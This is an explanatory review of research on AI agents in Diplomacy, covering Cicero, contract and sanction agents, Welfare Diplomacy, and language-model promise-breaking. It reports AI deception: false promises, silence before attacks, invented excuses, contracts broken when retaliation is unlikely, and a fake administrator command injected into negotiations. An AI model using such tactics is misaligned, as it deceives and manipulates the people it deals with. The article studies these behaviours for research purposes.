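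The result also doesn't show how much of Cicero's success came from its messages. The team did compare the orders Cicero gave with the ones it would have given before any talking that turn. Talking raised the number of supported moves that Cicero and another player successfully coordinated from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for the human players.

Games against other bots don't settle the question either. The table shows average scores for one copy of each version of Cicero.

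| Version | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| No intents and no filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Neither sends nor reads messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

Removing the intents and filters did not lower Cicero's score in these games. But the imitation agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages are usually allies, so they cooperated with whoever wrote to them most. Brown and colleagues conclude that such games are a poor test of message content. The best evidence that intents help is still the experts' ratings, which measured the quality of messages rather than their effect on results.

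### How Cicero has fared since

Cicero was the first agent to reach a human level in full-press Diplomacy, and later researchers have used it as the standard opponent. Richelieu slightly outscored it in full-press games, and DipLLM did so in no-press games.

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which the human players knew that an AI was taking part. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero took the other places. Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. It also usually held far more centres than people playing the same power. As Turkey, for example, it averaged 6.9 centres and people averaged 1.1.

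Wongkamjan and colleagues also conclude that people could reliably spot Cicero, but their result is weak evidence for this. By the end of a game, people's guesses had an average F-score of 0.81. This score combines the share of bots a player finds with the share of their accusations that are right, and a perfect score is 1. About two thirds of each person's opponents were Ciceros, so if the score measures how well people identified the bots, somebody who called every opponent a bot would have scored about 0.8.

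Their results on persuasion are more informative. They asked people for their planned orders before each negotiation and compared these with the orders people finally gave. When Cicero suggested a move that was not in a person's plan, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when another person suggested it. The program that detected suggestions made some mistakes, but those mistakes would have to differ a lot between Cicero's messages and people's to explain the gap.

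In another 180 games, Cicero played only against copies of itself. Three copies could send messages and four could not. Limiting the messages to game actions gave the talking copies an estimated 0.2 more centres than sending random messages from old games, but the true effect could easily be zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. *Democratizing Diplomacy* cites this work as a sign that special training in communication may matter less than researchers had assumed. However, copies of Cicero already share the same habits, so they have less need to talk than people do.

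Cicero's design would also be hard to transfer to another task. Marcus and Davis point out that the team built much of it by hand, including the separate modules and the deliberately damaged messages. They guess that even a new map or slightly different rules would require almost complete retraining, and that people would first have to play many thousands of games for that retraining.

### What the authors wrote about manipulation

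In the supplement, Brown and colleagues cite earlier warnings that a conversational agent may learn to "nudge its conversational partner" toward a goal. They say any manipulation through Cicero's intents is limited to plans in a board game, but acknowledge that the same technique could help somebody learn a skill or cheat somebody out of money. They call for more research on preventing misuse before anybody deploys it in the real world, and mention tools for detecting machine-written text and laws that require bots to identify themselves.

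Cicero chooses messages partly for their effect on the recipient. The supplement describes the value filter as a way to influence the partner's choices to Cicero's benefit. The filter doesn't check whether the response it encourages is also good for the partner, although the search assumes that partners look after their own interests.

The supplement also covers other risks, including privacy and gender bias. The website removed personal details from the messages before the team received them. Cicero tended to call other players "he", which the supplement links to the training data, where 75% of the pronouns counted were masculine and 1% feminine.

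Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), presents Diplomacy as a safe setting for studying such problems. It says reliably making language models follow particular intentions, and deciding what those intentions should be, "remain open and important problems".

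## Agreements between agents and punishment for breaking them

Cicero negotiates in ordinary English, which often makes it hard to say exactly what a player has promised. János Kramár and seven colleagues at DeepMind avoided this problem in a December 2022 paper in *Nature Communications*. Their agents exchange formal contracts about the coming turn, so anyone who sees the orders can tell whether a player kept one. The researchers first made the contracts binding, then built agents that could break them, and then gave other agents ways to retaliate.

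Earlier Diplomacy programs also made formal deals. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes an agent for BANDANA, a software framework in which one player can ask another to give a particular order on a particular turn. BANDANA doesn't let players break deals, so researchers can't use it to study how the ability to break them affects cooperation.

### Why learning agents fail to form alliances

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, an earlier DeepMind study by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), shows why agents might need contracts. It uses a small game called Gifting, in which three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player gives one of their own chips to another player or discards it. Whoever holds the most chips at the end gets a payoff of 1, and players who tie for first place share it.

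If everyone throws their chips away, each player gets a third of the reward. If two players swap chips instead, they get half each and the other player gets nothing. But a player who takes a chip and gives none back does better still, so each has a reason to distrust the other. Hughes and colleagues call this an **alliance dilemma** and found that one can arise in 54% of randomly generated three-player games of a simple type.

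Agents trained by reinforcement learning soon stopped giving chips away in Gifting. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that always returned the favour, the other agent learned to give. The agents therefore learned to cooperate only with a partner that was already reliable.

Contracts solved the problem. On each turn, an agent could propose a contract that named a partner and an action for each of them. If two agents proposed the same contract, the program forced both to comply. Two agents that could make contracts consistently shared the win against a third that could not.

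The researchers then replaced binding contracts with ones that agents could break for a penalty. An agent had six time steps to do what it had promised, and lost 1 point if it didn't. Since the whole game is worth only 1 point, breaking a contract could never leave an agent better off. But early in training, agents act at random and often break contracts by accident, so they learn to avoid the penalty by signing nothing. To prevent this, the training program made agents offer randomly chosen contracts at least half the time. The agents eventually learned to sign contracts to exchange chips and mostly honored them, though they gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts.

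In Gifting, the program imposes the fine. Diplomacy has no such referee, so the players have to punish each other.

### How the Diplomacy agents negotiate

Two of the 2022 paper's authors, Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, explain that a contract limits which orders a player may give. In one of their examples, a player may not move from the Ruhr to Burgundy and must move from Piedmont to Marseilles. A contract can restrict both sides in this way. The agents use one of two protocols to agree on contracts:

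- **Mutual Proposal:** two players have a deal if each proposes it to the other.
- **Propose-Choose:** players first make proposals, then choose among the contracts on offer. A deal takes effect only if both sides choose it.

The team added these protocols to agents that already played no-press Diplomacy. It called the result Baseline Negotiators, which always keep their contracts. To decide whether a contract is worth having, an agent simulates the next turn with and without it:

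1. Draw likely orders for all seven players with no contract in force, work out the resulting position, and estimate each side's chances from there. Repeat this many times and take the average.
2. Do the same again, but allow the two partners only the orders that the contract permits.
3. Compare the averages. A contract is worth signing only if both partners do better with it than without it.

Several contracts may pass this test, and the partners may prefer different ones. The agents choose among them with the **Nash bargaining solution**, which John Nash proposed in 1950. If dᵢ and dⱼ are the two players' expected results without a deal, and uᵢ(D) and uⱼ(D) are their expected results under contract D, the solution is the contract that maximises

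[uᵢ(D) − dᵢ] × [uⱼ(D) − dⱼ].

Suppose that without a deal, Austria has a 14% chance of winning and Turkey has a 12% chance. The figures in this table are invented.

| Contract | Austria's chance | Turkey's chance | Gains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria supports Turkey into Rumania | 15% | 22% | 1 and 10 | 10 |
| Turkey supports Austria into Rumania | 20% | 13% | 6 and 1 | 6 |
| Austria supports Turkey into Rumania, and Turkey stays out of Greece | 18% | 17% | 4 and 5 | 20 |

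The third contract wins, although the first has a larger total gain (11 points rather than 9). Multiplying the gains favours deals that are good for both sides, because the product is small whenever either player gains little.

The result also depends on how well each player would do without a deal. If Turkey had a 16% chance without one, it would gain 6 points from the first contract and only 1 from the third. The products would then be 6 and 4, so the agents would pick the first contract, and Turkey would get better terms because it needs the deal less.

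Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It never picks a deal if another would be better for both players, and it treats them alike if their situations are alike. Measuring one player's results on a different scale, or removing an option the players would not have chosen, does not change the deal it picks.

Under both protocols, Baseline Negotiators won significantly more often than agents that could not communicate. They took these extra wins from the players who couldn't make deals, so the advantage would disappear if all seven players could negotiate equally well.

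### Agents that break their contracts

The team then built two agents that sign contracts but aren't bound by them. A **Simple Deviator** chooses its orders as if it had never signed. A **Conditional Deviator** also ignores its own promises, but looks for the best orders assuming that its partners will keep theirs.

Austria's stab against Turkey in Bulgaria, from the first section, shows why this assumption is valuable. A Simple Deviator playing Austria might still support Turkey's move to Rumania if that were its best order. A Conditional Deviator expects the Turkish army to try to leave Bulgaria, as the contract requires. A unit ordered to move cannot receive support to defend its own province, so Austria can expect Bulgaria to be vulnerable.

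| Agent | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiators | Agents that can't communicate | Negotiators win significantly more often |
| Simple Deviators | Baseline Negotiators | Deviators win significantly more often |
| Conditional Deviators | Baseline Negotiators | Deviators win overwhelmingly more often |
| Conditional Deviators | Binary Negotiators | The deviators' advantage shrinks |
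| Conditional Deviators | Sanctioning Agents | The deviators' advantage shrinks much further |
| Learned Deviators | Sanctioning Agents | Deviators keep a slight advantage and over 99.7% of their contracts |

The last three rows involve agents that respond to a broken contract. **Binary Negotiators** stop negotiating with any player who has broken a contract with them. **Sanctioning Agents** go further and try to lower the breaker's score. A simple form of this goal is Vᵢ − cVⱼ, where Vᵢ is the agent's own expected score, Vⱼ is the breaker's, and c sets how much of its own score the agent will give up to lower the breaker's.

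### Why punishment works and what it costs

A player who breaks a contract gains something now and loses something on every later turn. Suppose the breach gains g points, future deals with the victim would have been worth b points per turn, and the victim's revenge costs the breaker h points per turn. With n turns left, the breach pays only if

g > n(b + h).

For example, a breach might gain 4 points, with b = 0.5. If the victim only refuses further deals, h = 0 and the breach is worthwhile whenever fewer than eight turns remain. If the victim also retaliates and the breaker loses 1 more point per turn (h = 1), the breach is worthwhile only in the last two turns. Real gains and losses vary from turn to turn, but this explains why sanctions deter more than shunning does. Shunning is also weaker because the breaker can keep making deals with players it hasn't yet betrayed.

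The **Learned Deviators** in the last row of the table learned much the same rule by playing many games against Sanctioning Agents and adjusting their behaviour to do as well as possible. They broke a contract only when the immediate gain was large and the victim could do little about it, which happened occasionally and late in the game.

The Learned Deviators kept 99.7% of their contracts, but that figure doesn't measure how much damage they did when they broke one. If an agent signed three contracts a turn for 20 turns, it would still break about one contract every five or six games at that rate. A single well-timed breach can decide a game, and these agents broke contracts when it would help them most. They kept the rest because they had learned the consequences of breaking them, not because they had any general preference for keeping promises.

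Punishment also hurts the punisher. If a Sanctioning Agent's attack lowers the score of the player that broke the agreement by 3 points and its own by 1, the other five players share a gain of 4 points without doing anything, because the scores always add up to the same total. The attack also doesn't undo the original betrayal. An agent that maximized only its own future score would therefore often choose not to retaliate, and a player that knew this would risk little by breaking an agreement. Sanctioning Agents are a credible threat because their programmers built them to retaliate anyway.

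Bachrach and Kramár recognise that cooperation may gradually break down if the agents can change, because a Sanctioning Agent could learn to break contracts itself, or to stop punishing others when doing so hurts its own position too much. They suggest that agents may also need to meet again in later games or have reputations that follow them. Tournaments with anonymous players, like the one Diplodocus played in, make both difficult.

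It's also unclear how well the results would carry over to negotiation in English. A Sanctioning Agent knows for certain whether to retaliate because it can check the orders against a contract. A promise like "I'll try to help you in the Balkans" is too vague to check this way, so a player might punish somebody by mistake and start a needless war.

### Changing what players want

Sanctions make it less attractive to break an agreement, but the game still rewards players for taking each other's centres. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed the scoring instead, so that all seven players could do well together. The map and the orders stay the same, with three new rules:

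- After each winter, every player receives **welfare points** equal to their number of supply centres minus their number of units. A player with five centres and two units gets three points.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years, and nobody wins by reaching 18 centres.
- Each player tries to collect as many welfare points as possible, regardless of how many the others have.

Players can keep fewer units than their centres can support. Disbanding an army earns a player a point every year but leaves their centres easier to attack. All players gain if they all disband, whereas under the normal scoring they cannot all gain.

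Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can be stable in a simplified version of the game with at least six players. Everyone takes one neutral centre and disbands all their units in an agreed year. If somebody rearms, the others join forces and take that player's centres. The peace relies on this threat of punishment, as the contracts did. No player can gain by departing from the plan alone, unless the agreed year is two years before the end, when a player could seize undefended centres too late for the others to retaliate. The earlier they all disband, the better off they are.

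Players can also disagree about which peace agreement they want. In a second simplified game, two players border the same neutral centre. A stable agreement can give the centre to either player, and each prefers the agreement in which it gets the centre.

### How language models played Welfare Diplomacy

To measure cooperation, Mukobi and colleagues use **Nash welfare**, which extends the product in Nash's bargaining formula to all the players:

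W = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (u₇ − d₇).

Here uᵢ is a player's average number of welfare points per year. Every d is set to zero, and the score is the seventh root of the result. It rewards equality as well as a high total, and it is zero if any player gets nothing. In the best possible game, six players take five centres each, one takes four, and all seven disband their units in the first winter, for a score of about 4.8.

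The researchers gave several language models the rules and had copies of each model play all seven powers in five games of ten game years each. GPT-4 did best, followed by Claude 2.0. Both cooperated better than players who moved at random, but many of the other models did no better than that, or did worse. GPT-4's players typically took neutral centres, agreed not to attack each other and steadily disbanded their units. Allowing more rounds of messages raised welfare, and removing messages lowered it considerably.

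This peace was easy to exploit. The researchers built an exploiter that at first behaved like the other GPT-4 players. After three years, or once the others had ten or fewer units in total, it began conquering its neighbours using FPPI-2, the network that Anthony and colleagues had trained for ordinary no-press Diplomacy. When it held more than ten centres, or when two years were left, it went back to playing like GPT-4 and disbanded its own units to collect points.

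A single exploiter profited by betraying the other six players. The published estimate of its gain is the best result from five games, in each of which the exploiter played a different power, so it probably overstates the average gain. The other players did little to protect themselves. In one game, Germany captured one of England's home centres, and England, which had no units left, still praised Germany for "upholding non-aggression pacts". France had one unit and made no plans to defend itself, even though Germany had just built three new units. Austria noticed the aggression but still disbanded its last unit.

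The models disarmed, as the equilibrium requires, but did not unite against players who rearmed, which it also requires. The wording of the game may have influenced them as much as its incentives did. *DSGBench* (2025), a later set of strategy games for language models, includes Welfare Diplomacy and tells the players that welfare points represent investment in "the welfare of its citizens". Mukobi and colleagues' players also talked constantly about peace and welfare. A player trying only to maximise points would have had good reason to stop disbanding units once a neighbour started taking its centres.

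The same doubt applies to the comparison with the standard game. GPT-4 players captured far fewer centres from each other under the welfare rules. In standard Diplomacy they planned attacks, and one player, as Austria, promised Russia a demilitarised zone in Galicia while ordering another army into it. The different scoring probably explains much of the difference, but the prompts also differed, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

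### Later use

Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) have since used Welfare Diplomacy to test communication. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, they had copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B play four-year games. In some games, three powers wrote in German, French or Arabic, the other four wrote in English, and a program translated between the groups. When all the players shared a language, meaningful messages led to higher welfare than random messages or none.

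Translation errors affected coordination more than final points. In 46 messages, the translator turned "disarmament" into its opposite. Games with more of these errors had more failed orders and more clashes between units, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.34, but welfare was almost unchanged. None of these games included an exploiter, so they don't show whether newer models have learned to defend themselves against one.

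The trusting behaviour of the 2023 models is a poor guide to how current models behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes experiments in which recent models consistently chose the selfish option in dilemmas they faced only once. Researchers have therefore returned to contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents must cross a board of tiles and can agree beforehand which tiles they will cover for each other. Some contracts are in a structured format that a program can read. In others, the whole conversation is the contract, and a separate model acts as judge.

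*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) finds that language-model agents still break contracts when it suits them, and that they negotiate less valuable contracts than a simple hand-written strategy does. It concludes that agents doing business with each other will need institutional incentives to keep their word. Otherwise, users may prefer agents that cheat, since the users would share in the profits.

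## Whether Cicero deceived the people it played with

Cicero made its promises in English rather than in formal contracts, and researchers disagree about how honest those promises were. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*.

Part of the disagreement is about which behaviour counts as deception. IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* separates acts of commission, such as sending misinformation, from acts of omission, such as withholding information. Cicero's case needs a finer division. Suppose Austria and Turkey are discussing Turkey's attack on Rumania:

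- **False promise:** Austria says it will support the attack while already planning to take Bulgaria from Turkey.
- **Changed plan:** Austria intends to give the support when it promises it, but later decides to attack Bulgaria.
- **Omission:** Austria plans to attack Bulgaria and doesn't mention it.
- **False excuse:** After attacking, Austria says that it entered the wrong order by mistake.

These can occur together. If Austria changes its plan and doesn't warn Turkey, that is also an omission.

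### What Meta claimed

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, as saying it was "designed to never intentionally backstab". His reason was that all its messages match its current plans. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also quotes his caveat that "sometimes it changes its mind".

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent behind a message as the orders that the two players would most likely give if neither wrote anything more. The word "currently" matters because Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message. It exchanged an average of 292 messages per game, or about 18 on each of the 16 turns with negotiation. A promise could therefore match Cicero's plan when it was sent but not a few seconds later.

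Lewis's claim rules out false promises, but it allows changed plans and doesn't address omissions or false excuses. The *Science* article reports that Cicero's messages occasionally contradicted its plans, so the claim may not fully hold even for false promises.

Park and colleagues use a much broader standard. They define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth, such as winning a game or imitating human text. Their test is whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human, so the system doesn't need beliefs or goals of its own. Each of the four kinds of behaviour can meet this definition if it is part of a pattern.

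Meta did not contest the charge of deception when the news agency AFP asked about it in 2024. According to the AFP report on SpaceDaily, the company said Cicero was "purely a research project" and that it had no plans to use the work in its products.

### The episodes

Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game that Cicero won as France. Cicero asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, then promised England support there. It then told Germany to move in and mentioned that England thought it had France's support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it made the promise to England after planning the invasion with Germany.

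The order of the messages doesn't prove this, because Cicero made a new plan after each message. It could have planned to attack, switched to supporting England, and switched back. *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. The paper argues that we should judge Cicero by whether its words and moves together misled and harmed another player.

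The promise may also have contradicted Cicero's plan from the start. When Cicero's language model writes to one player, its input includes the conversations with all the others, so it could have drawn on the talk with Germany and written the kind of reassurance that people send before an attack. A filter compares messages with the plan, but in the team's test on an early version of Cicero, about 0.9% of the messages that passed the filter still contradicted the plan. At that rate, about 50 of the 5,277 messages in the league would have done so, or slightly more than one per game. This estimate is rough because it depends on only seven messages in the test.

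Cicero's recorded plan when it wrote to England would show whether it made a false promise or changed its plan later. Park and colleagues rely on the messages alone. Under either explanation, Cicero told Germany about England's mistaken belief but did not correct England, and left England to act on that belief.

**The demilitarised zone.** In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of units, but soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Although this looks like a change of plan that Cicero hid from England, Cicero probably never planned to keep the agreement, because a demilitarised zone is supposed to last for several turns and Cicero's search plans only the current one. *We need to talk about Cicero* cites a reader's suggestion that a promise to keep Galicia demilitarised may just be what strong players tend to write in that position.

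Bakhtin and colleagues also say that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. A person who breaks such an agreement has to consider whether anyone will trust them in the next game year, which Cicero's planning did not directly account for.

Cicero, playing Austria, attacked a human Russia after the two had agreed not to fight. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered, "I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me." The attack is consistent with Cicero changing its plan after making the agreement. The explanation could still be a false excuse. Cicero's search predicts whether other players will attack, so the risk of a stab may have influenced its decision. But the language model receives planned orders, not the reasons for them, so it would have had to invent an explanation, whether or not it matched the real reason.

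During one game, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero falsely said that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

There is no sign that Cicero chose the excuse for that purpose. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that the language model often made up details about its personal life, because people often discuss such things in the training games. Park and colleagues' definition still covers the excuse, because it includes false statements that result from imitating people.

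These episodes show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. Park and colleagues report "numerous examples" in the transcripts but give no count. They also don't compare Cicero with the people in the same games, who were free to lie.

### Comparing messages with orders

Wongkamjan and colleagues made that comparison in their 24 games between people and copies of Cicero. People filled 69 of the places, and some played more than once. The researchers recruited them from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each turn allowed ten minutes for negotiation. The players marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and marked any message they received that they thought was a lie.

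To find broken promises, the researchers had people annotate 8,878 messages from earlier games with structured descriptions of their meaning. They used these annotations to train a program to extract the moves promised in a message, then compared those moves with the sender's final orders. For example, if Germany agreed to move to Sweden but attacked Norway, that counted as a broken commitment. The table also shows how often an attempt at persuasion changed the recipient's planned orders.

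| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but the program that detected broken commitments made many mistakes. In a sample of 4,792 messages, experts identified 28 lies. The program caught 20 of them and wrongly flagged 19 other messages. If its error rates were the same for every sender, the corrected rates would be about 0.5% for Cicero's messages to people and 1.3% for people's messages, a wider gap than in the table. But its error rates may have differed, because it sometimes misread short agreements like "Sure", and people may have written more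 of these.

The result also depends on counting broken commitments per message. Each Cicero player sent about 205 messages per game, and each human player sent about 107. Per player, the program found nearly the same number of broken commitments, 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people. But more of Cicero's were probably false alarms, because false alarms increase with the number of messages.

More importantly, the method can't separate false promises from changed plans, because it compares messages only with final orders. People change their plans too, as when France agreed in one game to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved there. The method also misses omissions, false excuses and lies about alliances. When a human playing Italy falsely told Cicero they were open to an alliance against Austria, the method found no broken commitment because Italy had not promised a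 specific move.

The players' own labels cover more kinds of lying. Players marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as lies, or 4.3%. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7% of all human messages were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, people lied in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to each other. They may have lied to Cicero more often because they thought it would not hold a grudge.

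The two measures mostly pick out different messages. In a sample of 1,611 human messages, the players marked 75 as lies and the experts identified 16, but only three messages were in both groups. Cicero can't label its own lies, so its broken commitments are not comparable with the 4.3% that people admitted to.

### Why people thought Cicero lied more

People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and 7.1% of other people's. In a survey after the games, people agreed in 45% of responses that the human players communicated transparently, compared with 17% for the AI players.

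These judgments are poor evidence that Cicero lied more. In messages between people, recipients suspected 162 of being lies, but only five of those were among the 45 that the senders admitted were lies. People may also have been quicker to suspect a player they had identified as a bot. And Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted each other or got the position wrong, which can look like lying.

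In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the study's authors, described Cicero's talk during a game as "garbage". He said Cicero repeats things Diplomacy players have said before, and that its talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". This is hard to reconcile with the low rate of broken commitments, or with the earlier test in which experts judged 93% of messages consistent with Cicero's plan. May could be right about what those measures leave out, such as talk of friendship and long-term alliances.

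The program was more reliable at detecting persuasion, and 81% of the cases it flagged were correct. Cicero and the human players each tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but Cicero succeeded less often. It was also harder to persuade than people were, which fits its design, since the search can override a friendly proposal. However, a player who persuades less can still mislead, since an attack may succeed just because the victim did not expect it.

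### Silence before an attack and apologies afterwards

Markus Zijlstra's account in the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues describes omissions and false excuses, which the study did not measure. He says that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans, but that it often stopped writing to a player once it had decided to stab them or do something else they would dislike. It sometimes also stopped writing to an ally who rejected its proposal and suggested something that suited Cicero less.

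He attributes the silence to the value filter rejecting every honest message, although the published version of that filter could not have caused the silence alone. The program that decides when to write may have contributed. Brown and colleagues say it imitates human timing without using Cicero's plans. They added a rule that makes Cicero try to write to any player it initially plans to cooperate with. After the first two game years, this rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns. No matching rule covers players Cicero plans to attack, so only friendly plans give it this extra prompt to write.

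On the next turn, Cicero often wrote something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and added that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it did this because people often apologise this way after a silence in the training games. Players often forgave the move as an understandable mistake and kept cooperating, while Cicero kept what it had gained. The excuse worked less well when Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player.

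Lewis cited Cicero's constant replanning as a defence against the charge of backstabbing, but that replanning also made the excuse "I didn't see your message" false in most cases. If a message arrived with enough time left, Cicero had already used it to make a new plan and had decided against what the player wanted. The excuse could be true by accident if the message came in the last few seconds.

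This sequence could have happened without any part of Cicero planning it. The search chose a profitable attack, the filters removed messages that would have revealed it, and the language model later wrote the kind of apology people usually write after a silence. The checks on Cicero's messages would not reliably stop such an apology, because it looks like a normal human message and doesn't contradict the new orders if Cicero now plans to cooperate. The value filter, which selects messages that lead the recipient to act in ways that help Cicero, could even favour the apology.

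Zijlstra was on the development team and knew the system well, but was relying on memory and doesn't say how many times this happened. The account is less flattering to Cicero than Meta's website, which presents Cicero's honesty as one of its strengths.

### When messages are honest but silence is selective

A player can mislead others without sending any false messages. Suppose an ally attacks on 10 turns out of 100 and never writes on those turns. On the other 90 it is friendly. It sends honest messages on 81 of them and runs out of time to write on the other nine. It is therefore silent on 19 turns and attacks on 10 of those, so the chance of an attack on a silent turn is 53%.

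A player who knew this would prepare for an attack whenever the ally went quiet, but Cicero's opponents in the league did not know it. They thought Cicero was a person with five minutes to handle six conversations, so its silence had an innocent explanation. The later apology supported that explanation and made the next silence less alarming. This may be why the apology stopped working on players who had heard it several times.

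This ally would score perfectly on the usual measure of honesty, the share of messages that are true. To detect the problem, researchers would have to compare how often Cicero wrote to players before attacking them and before cooperating with them. Neither Park and colleagues nor Wongkamjan and colleagues report this comparison, though it would need only the messages and orders from each game.

Designers could also require Cicero to tell a player whenever it dropped a promise it had made to them, and prevent the value filter from blocking that message. With such warnings, fewer of its attacks would succeed. Under the existing design, Cicero has to be honest only when it writes, and it tends to write when honesty does little harm to its position.

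## How often language models lie and break promises

Cicero's developers tried to make its messages match its plans. General-purpose language models now also play full-press Diplomacy, but nothing in the software makes their moves match their promises. In one set of games, models broke between a tenth and three quarters of their promises, depending on the model and the kind of promise. Such figures also depend heavily on the game, the instructions and what the researchers count as a lie.

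### What a model sees and writes down

Those games ran on a harness, a program that connects a language model to the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes how the harness lets models play without special training. (Good Start Labs later trained Qwen3 on it.) Each turn, the harness sends the model a text description of the board, the recent orders and their results, and a list of possible orders. For every unit, it also works out the nearest foreign units, the nearest centres to capture and the shortest path to each. The model also gets back its own notes on its goals, its private diary, and its rating of each other power on a five-step scale from "Enemy" to "Ally".

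A turn then has three stages:

1. **Negotiate.** All seven models write at the same time, either privately or to everybody. The benchmark games have three rounds of messages per turn.
2. **Take notes.** Each model summarises the talks, updates its ratings and goals, and writes down its intent for the coming orders. The prompt asks which moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them".
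3. **Give orders.** The model explains its reasoning and lists its orders. If the reply is unusable, the program tries again, and eventually orders the units to hold.

Researchers lacked this kind of record when they argued about Cicero's promise to England. If a model promises support, writes that it doesn't intend to give it, and then attacks, the promise was probably false from the start. But the model writes its intent after the talks, so it could have changed its plan since making the promise. The prompt also includes a reminder that the model can break promises.

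### Scores and prompts

To compare models, the researchers had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. France scored a point for each year it survived and each centre it held at the end, and if it won, it also got a point for each year left. If years count from 1900, as the published scores imply, surviving to the end with four centres earns 25 + 4 = 29 points, and winning in 1915 with 18 centres earns 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

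| Model playing France | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot AI) | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small (Mistral AI) | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better, but the test can't distinguish between the top four. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025 and are much less capable than current ones.

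Instructions made a large difference to how the models played. After two rounds of firmer advice to attack, Mistral-Small still left many of its units holding. A third version, which included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", cut the share of units holding to 24.1%, less than half the original share. With this prompt, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. Some models respond to such prompts more than others. In later games described in Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, GPT-5 improved sharply with an aggressive prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4 was competitive without one.

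The researchers also wondered whether friendship holds a player back. The other powers rated o3 more warmly than Kimi-K2, even when o3 had a large army, yet o3 scored only 0.65 points more in games with messages. Without messages, it led by 3.1 points. The difference between these leads could easily be chance, since the published p-values imply that it is smaller than its standard error. If the difference is real, o3 may have been reluctant to attack its friends.

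### Replaying a single moment

Full games use a lot of text and vary widely, so the harness can also replay one turn many times from the same position. This method, called Critical State Analysis, uses about one-eightieth as much text as playing the same number of full games.

In one such experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one turn of negotiation to change their minds. The researchers told it which method to use: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, or an appeal to fairness. In a sixth version, Turkey could insert a fake command from an administrator telling the recipient to obey. The researchers ran 20 trials of each method with several models as Turkey, while Mistral-Small played the other powers. Turkey succeeded with a power if that power stopped rating it as an enemy.

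The fake command worked 31% of the time and lies 11%. Lies and apologies did clearly better than reason or the appeals to empathy and fairness. The models apologised because their prompts told them to, so the success of apologies is poor evidence that Mistral-Small responds to authentic regret, as the paper suggests. The experiment measures how gullible one small model was and how well others could deceive it on request, but not how often they would choose to.

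### Every's games

The first widely noticed evidence about that choice came from AI Diplomacy, an early version of the harness, which the media company Every released in June 2025. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025) reports dozens of games, some 36 hours long. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful player, and it built long alliances that it did not mean to keep. Claude Opus 4, by contrast, refused to betray its allies even when it was losing, according to *AI Diplomacy*, the makers' launch post on Product Hunt.

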